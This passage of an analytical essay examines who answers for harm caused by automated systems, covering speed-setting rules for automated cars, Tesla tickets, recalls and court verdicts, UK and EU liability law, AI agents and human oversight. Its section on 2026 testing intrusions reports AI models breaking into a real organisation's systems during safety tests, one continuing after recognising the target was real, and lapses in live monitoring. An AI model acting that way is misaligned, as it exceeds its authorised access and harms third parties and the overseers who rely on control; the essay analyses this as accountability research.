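Schwendinger (2024), in *It wasn't me. Responsibility for accidents with autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, proposes the much simpler rule that whoever decides how fast the car goes should bear responsibility for a crash, and more of it the faster they let the car go. Schwendinger argues that speed is the most important factor in severe crashes, that investigators can measure it, and that people already judge drivers by it. He also expects speed to become more important as automation removes other causes such as tiredness and distraction. He thinks it is a better guide than abstract "ethics settings" because most people know roughly what it means to drive faster, but not what it means to move a dial between mobility and other people's interests.

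The rule works best for a driver who controls the speed. If the owner of an automated car sets it to 100 km/h in a town and it kills someone, he is the natural person to blame. If he tried to slow down and the controls failed, he may still owe some compensation because he put the car on the road, but a negligent supplier would deserve most of the blame. Schwendinger also imagines a case in which the software recommends a high speed and the driver accepts it although he fears it is too fast. If the software's advice has been reasonable so far, he suggests that they might split the moral responsibility equally. It seems better to hold the driver fully responsible for ignoring his own doubts, and the developer responsible for the bad advice to the extent that it could have known better.

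In another of Schwendinger's examples, a car is going uphill at 20 km/h when a cyclist races down at 60, hits it and dies. Most or all of the responsibility belongs to the cyclist, because she couldn't have stopped in time. If both were doing 50, the driver would bear the larger share, since a car at that speed is much more dangerous to a cyclist than a cyclist is to a car. So even Schwendinger judges a speed by the danger it creates for other people, not by the speedometer reading alone.

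The second case is a robotaxi user who can't set a speed but can choose between a cautious trip of 25 minutes, a normal one of 20 and a more aggressive one of 15. Schwendinger thinks that her responsibility grows with the faster options, though the company has a duty to make all of them safe. This gives her too much responsibility if all three trips are legal. She doesn't know where the car will save the five minutes, and may reasonably assume that it will take gaps in traffic a little sooner. The company knows what the faster option does on each street. Schwendinger himself says that companies shouldn't be able to shift all responsibility to users who unwittingly pick a travel time. His view is more convincing in his emergency version, in which a user rushing to hospital chooses an option marked as at her own risk, and the car then ignores stop signs and speed limits.

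His third case is a passenger who gets on a driverless public bus. The passenger bears no responsibility, because he has no say in the speed and the bus would have run without him. Schwendinger instead holds the manufacturer responsible, and possibly the lawmakers who set the speed limit. If the limit outside a school is 70 km/h and a child runs into the road, he thinks the lawmakers share at least the moral responsibility. This is a strength of the proposal, because most discussions of automated cars take the speed limit for granted.

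Schwendinger considers the objection that software, speed limits, weather and the user's preferences may all affect a car's speed, so asking who set the speed could just bring back the responsibility gap. He replies that this question is still easier than asking who is responsible for the car in general. How a speed came about depends on physical and digital facts, which event data recorders can preserve, so he claims that the question can always be answered. If it can't be answered for current cars, he wants manufacturers to build the next generation so that it can.

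He is probably right that the question is easier, but "always soluble" goes too far. A recorder in Lambert's car could narrow down the cause, but it couldn't show why a large network settled on 78 instead of 70, or whether anyone at Tesla knew that it would. It also wouldn't settle whether choosing the profile counts as choosing the speed, which is what Lambert and Tesla would disagree about. Schwendinger's practical suggestion is more useful here. He proposes that the car ask the driver before a trip whether to use his own speed settings and accept more responsibility, or use the manufacturer's and accept less. That would settle much of the dispute in advance, as long as the driver's setting controlled the speed.

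The proposal also doesn't specify how responsibility should rise with speed. Suppose Lambert answers for the 15 km/h over the limit that he wanted and Tesla for the other 13. Lambert's share is then 54% of the excess speed but only 38% of the extra fatal risk under the fourth-power rule, because the last 13 km/h add more risk than the first 15. The risk measure is closer to what Schwendinger cares about, though in towns the rule probably exaggerates the difference. Neither figure accounts for the fact that Lambert could have braked.

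Speed also isn't always what went wrong. None of the seven failures that contributed to the crash in Tempe was a choice of speed, although a slower car would have had more time. Schwendinger accepts that other things count, including negligence, who owns the car and who profits from it, and he presents speed only as a place to start. That works well for Lambert's ticket. But if a car brakes late at a legal 48 km/h, asking who chose the speed leads investigators to the people who set the limit, when they should be talking to the people who tested the brakes.

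## Whom does the law hold to account for an automated car's speed?

When a human supervises the car, traffic law holds the driver to account for its speed. In August 2026 an officer in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla that was doing 64 mph (103 km/h) in a 45 mph (72 km/h) zone. The man in the driving seat said "I wasn't driving" and told the officer to complain to Tesla's customer service. The officer answered that the car had no driver's licence and asked for the man's, according to CBS News' *"I wasn't driving," police remind Colorado drivers they are responsible*. The officer gave the man the ticket. TechRadar reports that the officer also told him he had stopped other people with Autopilot on before.

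The remark about the licence is close to the legal reason. A spokesman for California's DMV explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a ticket for a moving violation goes on a person's licence and is meant to change how that person drives. This may well work in Parker, since the driver can brake next time, pick a slower profile or leave the system off, but the ticket doesn't change what the software does in anyone else's car.

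NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, likewise holds the human fully responsible for driving a car with a Level 2 system. That makes the driver the right person to ticket, but it doesn't protect the manufacturer from a recall or a lawsuit, because neither depends on who was driving.

### How US law reaches the maker of a supervised car

Federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports that the software had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. It was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people, according to a Xinhua text in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Tesla updated its software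 the same week, probably to version 14, which removed the speed offset.

NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which it looks into whether there may be a defect. By December 2025 it had counted about 80 alleged violations and asked Tesla for detailed data. It doesn't seem to have announced a conclusion since.

A separate NHTSA investigation into how the software performs in sun glare, fog and dust has got further. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and raised it to an engineering analysis in 2026, which means the problem may be real and significant. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page are either completely redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction. Tesla therefore has to explain itself to a regulator that can impose consequences,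 but people who share the road with its cars learn little of what it says.

Neither investigation is mainly about speed, but an earlier recall was partly about it. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the Beta version of Full Self-Driving. Most of the recall notice concerned junctions, but it also listed responding too little to changes in the posted speed limit and failing to account adequately for drivers who set the car's speed above the limit. The remedy was a software update. So a regulator can treat speeding as a defect in a car even though a human is supposed to be supervising. NHTSA would have to show that the Standard profile creates an unreasonable risk, and it could reasonably start with drivers' complaints about the same road.

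### The Benavides verdict

Courts can also hold the manufacturer liable, and can divide the fault between it and the driver. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

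In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. The $43 million is a third of the total loss of about $129 million, and McGee was held responsible for the other two thirds. Juries don't have to show how they arrive at such percentages, so nobody can check the assumptions behind the 33% the way they could check those behind a Shapley calculation.

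Tesla has said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. If so, he chose to drive at 62 mph, and a rule based only on who set the speed would have made him solely responsible for the crash. The jury evidently thought something else had also gone wrong. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side argues on appeal that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash. Their argument concerns what Tesla had led him to expect before he reached for the phone and what the car failed to do afterward.

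The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when the company again asked the court to vacate the verdict. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). California's AB 316 wouldn't block this argument, because Tesla is blaming the driver, not the software.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation is $129 million, which would cut the total from $243 million to $172 million. The $200 million in punitive damages is only about one and a half times the compensation for the whole loss. If the court bases the limit on Tesla's share, dividing the fault can reduce both the compensation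 a defendant owes and the maximum it can be made to pay in punitive damages.

Evidence about the pedals can also point to the driver. In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding makes the driver the obvious person to answer for the speed. Someone could still ask whether the car should have let a driver accelerate into a house, but a company facing only that question is in a much better position than Tesla was in Miami.

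### Driverless cars in California

In 2025 police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car but couldn't write a ticket, because California law allowed them to ticket only a licensed person. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules to close this gap, and since 1 July 2026 officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

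The underlying statute is section 38752 of the Vehicle Code. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, it requires the manufacturer to pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours of its issue, unless the DMV sets another deadline. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the period as 72 hours from receipt. A notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened.

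These notices, which news reports call tickets, mainly start a DMV review of the incident to decide what the company has to correct. If the company can't correct it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a statement Jacobs quotes in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size and where, in what weather and how fast it drives. These powers suit a fleet better than fines would, because a speed limit on the whole fleet removes the violation. If each of 1,000 robotaxis were fined $300 once a month, for example, the company would owe $3.6 million a year, which it might simply pay if faster trips earned it more.

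No individual notice seems to be public yet, but on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It cited three robotaxis that had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another that had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars as they slowed traffic on Highway 280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents came despite an earlier restriction, and after Waymo had made corrections following similar incidents in May. The ban stays until Waymo shows that its new corrections work. It isn't clear whether a notice played any part in the ban.

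Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. For a regulator, that is a reason to act early. A court can't award damages until someone is hurt, but the DMV could respond to a pattern of dangerous driving before it killed a construction worker. Waymo's crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so the ban addresses the cars' poor driving in construction zones rather than judging them worse than human drivers overall. Waymo also stopped freeway service in other states, so California's order affected how its cars drive well beyond the state.

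If a robotaxi with no driver had done 78 in a 50 zone in California, the complaint would have gone to a company that could change the setting, and then to an agency that could make it do so. In Lambert's case, the ticket went to the driver, the only person involved who had been asking for a way to set a lower speed. Californian police can use the notice when nobody is driving, but a supervised car has a driver, so the older ticket system still applies.

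### The British Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns these duties before automated cars become common. Each type of automated car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is generally responsible for ensuring the car continues to meet the legal test for self-driving. A car passes the test only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so that they can step in immediately. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car with a driving profile that regularly does 78 in a 50 zone would be very unlikely to be authorised.

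Some automated cars will still have a person at the controls, whom the Act calls the user in charge. While the car is driving itself, that person commits no offence through the way it drives, including speeding. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance, and must be fit to take over. If the car signals them to take over, the immunity ends after a transition period, whether or not they respond. Where there is no user in charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the trip.

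If an authorised car speeds, the regulator can order the company to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. It restricts marketing that could lead people to think a car drives itself when it doesn't. With these rules in force, Tesla would have had trouble selling a Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving".

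Who is responsible depends on whether a human has to monitor the car. Tesla's current system requires this, so a driver like Lambert would still get the ticket in Britain. The Act prevents a company from telling a customer that he may stop watching and then blaming him for not having watched. This distinction is sensible because it matches what a person can do, but it leaves the law for supervised cars almost unchanged.

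An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly caused by their negligence in switching the system on at an unsuitable time. This exception covers the decision to deploy the system. The Act has no similar exception for failing to supervise it, because the car was supposed to need no supervision.

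In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no court will rule for some time on where a user's immunity ends. The hardest cases will probably concern the seconds after a request to take over, when a user who has legitimately been reading a book becomes responsible for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

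### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further on compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to have national laws in place. It covers injured people, including pedestrians who never bought the product. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive determines who pays after harm occurs, whereas the EU AI Act sets duties for companies beforehand.

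Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and a court must consider its foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The warning in Tesla's manual not to rely on the system alone for speed limits would therefore give Tesla little protection if a court found that Standard itself was too fast. The Dutch authority's approval of a margin of 10% over the limit wouldn't help Tesla much either, because it allows Tesla to offer the feature but doesn't require it to.

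The new directive's rule on updates matters most for speed. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an update makes a car drive faster in towns, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the car was fine when it left the factory. A manufacturer that learns that a profile speeds on certain roads can be liable for failing to correct it.

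Cars sold earlier remain under the old directive, but perhaps not permanently. If an update substantially modifies a product, the modified product can count as new from that moment. Lawyers are likely to argue for years about whether a major new version of driving software is a substantial modification, and a manufacturer might have an incentive to describe its updates as minor.

Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided that the victim shows that the defect or the link is at least likely. A pedestrian can't work out why a network with billions of parameters set the speed at 78, and under this rule much of the risk from not knowing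 falls on the company that built the network. The rule also gives the company a good reason to keep logs.

If a defective profile and an inattentive driver together injure the pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation and has to seek the driver's share under national law. Compensation can fall only if the injured person was partly at fault. An EU victim in a case like Benavides could therefore claim the whole loss from the carmaker if the court found a defect. The directive doesn't help someone in Lambert's position, because it doesn't count a speeding ticket as damage.

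### How liability affects what developers build

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) uses game theory to model how such rules change behaviour. In the model, a lawmaker first chooses a liability rule. The manufacturer then decides how careful its automated cars should be, weighing the cost of sensors against the expected loss from crashes. Human drivers choose their own level of care last, in response to the automated cars and to one another. The more weight the manufacturer puts on crash losses relative to sensor costs, the more care it chooses.

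A stripped-down version of the manufacturer's decision shows the effect of liability. This illustration is much simpler than their model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company spends x euros per car on sensors and testing, the expected crash losses over the car's life are K/x, and the company expects to pay a share λ of them. It puts weight s on its own spending and weight c on what it will have to pay out:

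cost per car = s·x + c·λ·K/x

The cheapest level of spending is:

x* = √(c·λ·K/s)

The liability share λ and the weight c appear only as a product, so halving a company's liability has the same effect as halving the weight it gives to crash losses. In this sense, liability law helps set the weights in the objective. The table assumes s = c and K = 4 million.

| Share of crash losses the company pays | Spending on safety per car | Expected crash losses per car | Total |
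|---|---|---|---|
| All | €2,000 | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| A third | €1,155 | €3,464 | €4,619 |
| A quarter | €1,000 | €4,000 | €5,000 |
| A tenth | €632 | €6,325 | €6,957 |

A company that expects to pay a third of the losses saves €845 per car on safety, and crash losses rise by €1,464.

The same reasoning applies to speed. Suppose a manufacturer counts all of the time it saves its customers but only a third of the harm, because it expects to pay for only that third. Under the earlier formula, in which fatal risk rises with the fourth power of speed, it would choose a speed 25% higher than if it counted all the harm. A car that would otherwise do 50 km/h would do 62, with 2.4 times the fatal risk.

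Punitive damages can also make up for harm that companies would otherwise not pay for, because many victims never sue, or lose because they can't prove what the software did. Tesla's $243 million is about 1.9 times the whole loss in the Benavides case. A company that expected to pay that much after every crash would spend more on safety than the risk justifies. If comparable victims recovered money in only about half of all cases, however, its average payment would roughly equal the harm.

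Di, Chen and Talley also find that human drivers may become less careful when they believe the road has become safer, a problem economists call moral hazard. This can cancel part of the benefit of better automated cars, and a rule that applies only to the manufacturer would not address it.

The model assumes that everyone acts rationally to minimise their own costs and understands how the others will respond. It also assumes that one manufacturer makes all the automated cars, and its results come from numerical examples, not crash data. Real companies also fear bad publicity, may be unsure how much care reduces crashes, and may discount a verdict that could come seven years later. The model is therefore better evidence of how a liability rule changes behaviour than of how much. The direction of the change is still useful to know, since Tesla decides what Standard does while lawyers argue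 about who pays for it.

### One party or several?

The case for making a single party answer for a crash is partly practical. Benavides died in April 2019, and more than seven years later a court was still deciding whether Tesla had to pay. If the law had named one payer in advance, the victims might have been paid within months. Dividing the loss also leaves the victim with the risk that one of the parties can't pay. On the jury's figures, McGee's share would be about $86 million, which few private drivers could pay.

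A single liable party also can't blame anyone else. If the manufacturer pays for every crash, it bears the whole cost of a fast driving profile, and only it can correct that profile in every car. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers similarly argues in the Benavides appeal that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

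A trade association of manufacturers objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This is a fair objection to making the manufacturer pay for everything a driver does, but it is less convincing when the manufacturer could foresee and reduce the recklessness. Any company that sells driver assistance knows that some drivers will pick up their phones, and it decides how soon the car detects this.

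Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce have warned the same court that the verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The most persuasive form of this worry is about competition with human drivers. Suppose an automated car causes €2,000 of harm over its life and an ordinary car causes €6,000, but the automated car's maker pays for all of its harm while the ordinary driver's insurance covers only €1,500. The safer car then has the larger liability bill, so some buyers will choose the more dangerous one. This is a real problem, but requiring ordinary drivers to carry better insurance could solve it without excusing the manufacturer.

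Dividing the fault seems fairer, since McGee looked for his phone at 62 mph and it would be strange if he bore none of it. Division also gives each party some reason to be careful. But simply splitting the losses gives them too little, as the table shows, because each pays for only part of the harm it could prevent.

A fault standard can fix this. Suppose, in the same illustration, that a court expects a careful company to spend €2,000 per car. A company that spends this much pays nothing towards the losses, while one that spends less is at fault and pays a third of them. The lowest total cost for a company at fault, including what it pays to victims, is then €2,309, so it does better to meet the standard. If its share were below a quarter, carelessness would be cheaper. Apportioning fault can therefore keep a manufacturer careful without making it pay for all the losses, but only if the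 court knows what proper care is and the share a careless company pays is large enough. Courts will often struggle to determine what proper care is, because the company has most of the evidence.

The two approaches can be combined, because the party that pays the victim need not bear the final cost. The EU directive allows the victim to claim everything from the manufacturer, and the British insurer pays first and sorts out the fault later. Both spare the injured person a dispute over shares of liability, which companies and insurers can then settle among themselves and can better afford. This looks better than either pure rule, provided that insurers do recover the money from those at fault. If an insurer finds it too expensive to sue a carmaker over each small crash, it will spread the cost over all its customers' premiums, and the carmaker will pay nothing.

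When a car speeds and hits nobody, the police can ticket the driver, and a regulator can separately require the manufacturer to explain the speed and correct it. For supervised cars, the second step is mostly missing. The officer in Parker had stopped other drivers with Autopilot on before, a pattern a regulator would want to know about. Drivers who blamed the software would still have to pay their fines, but if officers recorded those claims and sent them to NHTSA, the agency could check them against Tesla's logs and find out how many were true.

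## Do the same layers work for AI agents and other automated decisions?

The design, deployment and override layers also apply to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task by taking many actions with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026, shops, books travel, sends emails and makes payments for its users. It had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*.

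Suppose someone asks an agent like this to book a cheap trip to Lisbon, and it buys a nonrefundable ticket.

| Layer | Who acts | What they decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The model's developer, and often another company that builds the product | Training, built-in limits, and which actions need approval | Whether the agent may make a purchase it can't undo |
| Deployment | The user or business that hands over the task | Tools, permissions and the goal | Access to a payment card, and the word "cheap" |
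| Override | The person who approves or stops actions | Whether a particular action goes ahead | A request to confirm the ticket, if the agent makes one |

Like Tesla's Standard profile, "cheap" expresses a preference without setting a limit. A maximum price would have been clearer, but it wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the user never thought about refunds.

### What differs from a car

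Tesla writes the driving software, builds the car and sends out the updates, but an airline's AI customer service agent may involve a model developer, a software company that adds tools and instructions, and the airline, which supplies the refund policy. The model developer would see the software company as a deployer, while the airline would see it as a designer. None of the three can see everything the others chose. The customer can't be expected to work out which of them made the mistake, so it seems right that the airline should answer first, as Air Canada had to for its chatbot, and then raise it with its suppliers.

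An agent's task is also more open-ended than a self-driving car's. The car has to reach a place by road, and its operational design domain describes the roads. An agent with a browser and an email account can pursue a goal in more ways than its developer or user can foresee. This makes permissions more important than instructions. An agent that can read emails but not send them can't send the wrong one, whatever it concludes about the user's wishes. Similarly, a working speed cap limits a car's speed whatever its software decides.

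Anyone could compare Lambert's 78 km/h with the 50 on the sign, but most of an agent's actions have no posted limit. A spending cap comes closest, but it doesn't cover harm that has no price, and deleting one file can do more damage than sending a thousand messages. The law prohibits some actions, such as fraud, but it doesn't specify which of a user's own files an agent may delete. Somebody has to write that down for each job, or the user and the developer will argue afterwards about what the agent was supposed to do.

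Agents can also act too often for a person to check everything. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and a reviewer needs 20 seconds for each. Reviewing them all takes three hours and 20 minutes, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. If the reviewer checks a random 5% instead, a single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unchecked. If the agent stops for review only before actions that nobody can undo, and there are 12 of those, the reviews take four minutes. This approach depends on the developer correctly identifying those actions, so part of the override decision moves into the design layer.

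Approval also means little if the person can't judge what they are approving. In September 2026, an outside researcher found a flaw in Muse that could have exposed a user's emails and files. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, an attack would have worked only if the user pressed "allow" on a security notice, and Meta responded by making such notices more visible. That may stop some people from pressing "allow", but an ordinary user can't inspect a web page for hidden dangers. A user who pressed it would have helped cause the leak but wouldn't have been the right person to explain it.

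### Where software developers draw the line

Professional programmers are in a better position to judge an agent's work. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft how much of their own work they would leave to AI. They emailed 8,000 people and received 1,193 responses, but kept only 448, mainly because many of the others gave no usable answers to the open questions. Participants rated how important and demanding their tasks were, how much they identified with them and how accountable they felt for the result. They then described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they didn't want it to handle.

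This produced 1,535 answers about particular tasks, which the researchers placed on a five-level scale. At level 1, AI has no role, and at level 2 it only makes suggestions. At level 3 it produces the work, which takes effect only if the developer approves. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes, which is close to Lambert's position as he supervised his car. At level 5 it acts with little or no human involvement. Three language models from different companies sorted the answers under fixed rules, and the majority determined each answer's level. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants by hand, and their results closely matched the models'.

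Developers chose level 3 or lower in 74% of the answers. They were more cautious about design, planning, mentoring and communication, where the typical answer was level 2. Across all answers, 10% were level 4 and 16% accepted full automation, so people who stop requiring approval may not care much about keeping a veto.

The researchers then looked separately at the step from level 2 to level 3, which lets AI act, and the step from level 3 to level 4, which lets it decide. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act. Accountability had no clear effect on whether they let it decide, but identifying with the task made them less willing to do so, and a heavy workload made them more willing.

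Choudhuri and colleagues explain this by what a developer gives up at each step. At the first step, AI writes the code, but the developer who submits it has to answer for its errors. One participant said that approving code "puts my name on it". At the second step, the developer also gives up the final judgment. People who see a task as central to their profession want to keep that judgment, while people with too much to do may be glad to give it up, because approving work also takes time.

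The effects are small. A one-standard-deviation rise in felt accountability lowered the odds of letting AI act by 18%, which would take a developer from a 50% chance to about 45%. It lowered the odds of letting AI decide by 9%, but the margins of error overlap so much that the two true effects could be equal. The evidence of a difference is somewhat better for workload, which barely changed the odds of letting AI act but raised the odds of letting it decide by 20%. All of the participants worked for one company that encourages the use of AI, and they described what they wanted rather than what they do when a deadline is close.

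If the workload result holds, human override would be less reliable, because people would give up approval when they have the least time to notice mistakes. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers should answer for how they reviewed AI's work as well as for the finished product. That is fair if their employer gives them time to review it. A manager who doubles the output target without changing the review rule has made a deployment decision, and should answer for the reviews that no longer happen.

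### Who was responsible for the 2026 testing intrusions?

In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a safety test. In a statement reported by CTV News, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company, had given the model internet access. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents the week before. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the incidents its customers disclosed to the same underlying issue.

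Developers set the limits on their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models ran without the safeguards of the released versions because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but didn't limit where they could search for the secret information they had to find. Meta has published less. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company in a letter who is authorised to approve a test with reduced safeguards.

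Irregular built the test environment, left internet access on by mistake, and gave a fictional target company a name that turned out to match a real web domain. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need internet access, so an engineer who saw the connection might not have known it was a mistake. Anthropic calls the cause a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and agree on it with the customer. Under the tracing test, one person should have known both what the model was told in the prompt and what the network allowed, but Anthropic knew the first and Irregular was in a position to know the second.

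Either the developers or Irregular could have stopped the intrusions. Anthropic concedes that it or Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the logs in real time. According to KRDO, Meta learned of its breach from Irregular, so Meta's own staff had apparently not noticed it. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the developers had not monitored the tests live.

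Irregular replies that monitoring is difficult because it runs thousands of simulations within two or three days, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and the logs are full of suspicious activity, since the models' task is to attack something. Reading everything is clearly impossible. At ten minutes each, the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic went through would take one person about 14 working years. But finding out that a supposedly closed network was sending traffic to the internet did not require reading everything. There was also plenty of time to notice, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to a later assessment by Anthropic.

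The same assessment corrects Anthropic's first explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. One recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. In a simulated test based on these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour. But if models behave this differently in the same environment, the environment can't be the only cause.

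Meta's statement is therefore incomplete. The misconfiguration explains how the model reached the internet, but not why it then attacked a real organisation or why nobody at Meta was in a position to stop it. Irregular should answer for the open connection and the company name. Meta should answer for the model, its checks on its tester and the monitoring, and Irregular's mistake doesn't reduce any of those duties. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good rule for deciding what to repair, but as an account of who was at fault it would understate Irregular's share.

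Contracts could make the next dispute easier to settle. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that such contracts cover the test itself but not the testing company's infrastructure. It recommends that every test leave a record of the configuration, the changes and who approved them, like the record a software team keeps for each release. If Meta and Irregular had both signed a record stating whether the test had internet access, at least one of them would have had a reason to check.

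### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act makes a similar division for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help decide who gets welfare benefits. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, have it assessed before sale, keep the documentation and correct faults. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 connects the two by requiring the provider to design the system so that those people can understand its limits, avoid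 trusting it too much, reverse its output and stop it.

None of these articles places a duty on the overseer personally. The two companies must give the overseer the means to intervene, which fits the principle that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability and authority. An employer could still discipline an employee who approved a bad decision, but it would be in a weak position if it hadn't trained her and had assigned her 200 cases a day.

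Under Article 25 of the Act, a business also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapted a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider without having trained a model. But an agent that books flights or edits code usually won't count as high-risk, so these articles don't cover most of the agents described above. They would also have done little to settle the argument between Meta and Irregular, because the Act largely exempts testing before a system goes on the market.

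The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The main ones were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

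Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, which stay under vehicle approval law. When the European Commission writes new approval rules for AI that serves as a safety component in a car, it must take into account the Act's technical requirements, including the one on human oversight. It doesn't have to do the same for the duties of providers (Article 16) and deployers (Article 26). Those duties will therefore be little help to a European driver who wants to know why a car was speeding, and who depends instead on authorities such as the Dutch RDW.

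### Can human oversight make a flawed algorithm acceptable?

Governments often rely on the override layer when they use software to help make decisions about benefits, policing or bail. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee such systems. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm then treats someone unjustly, the agency and the vendor can say the official should have caught it.

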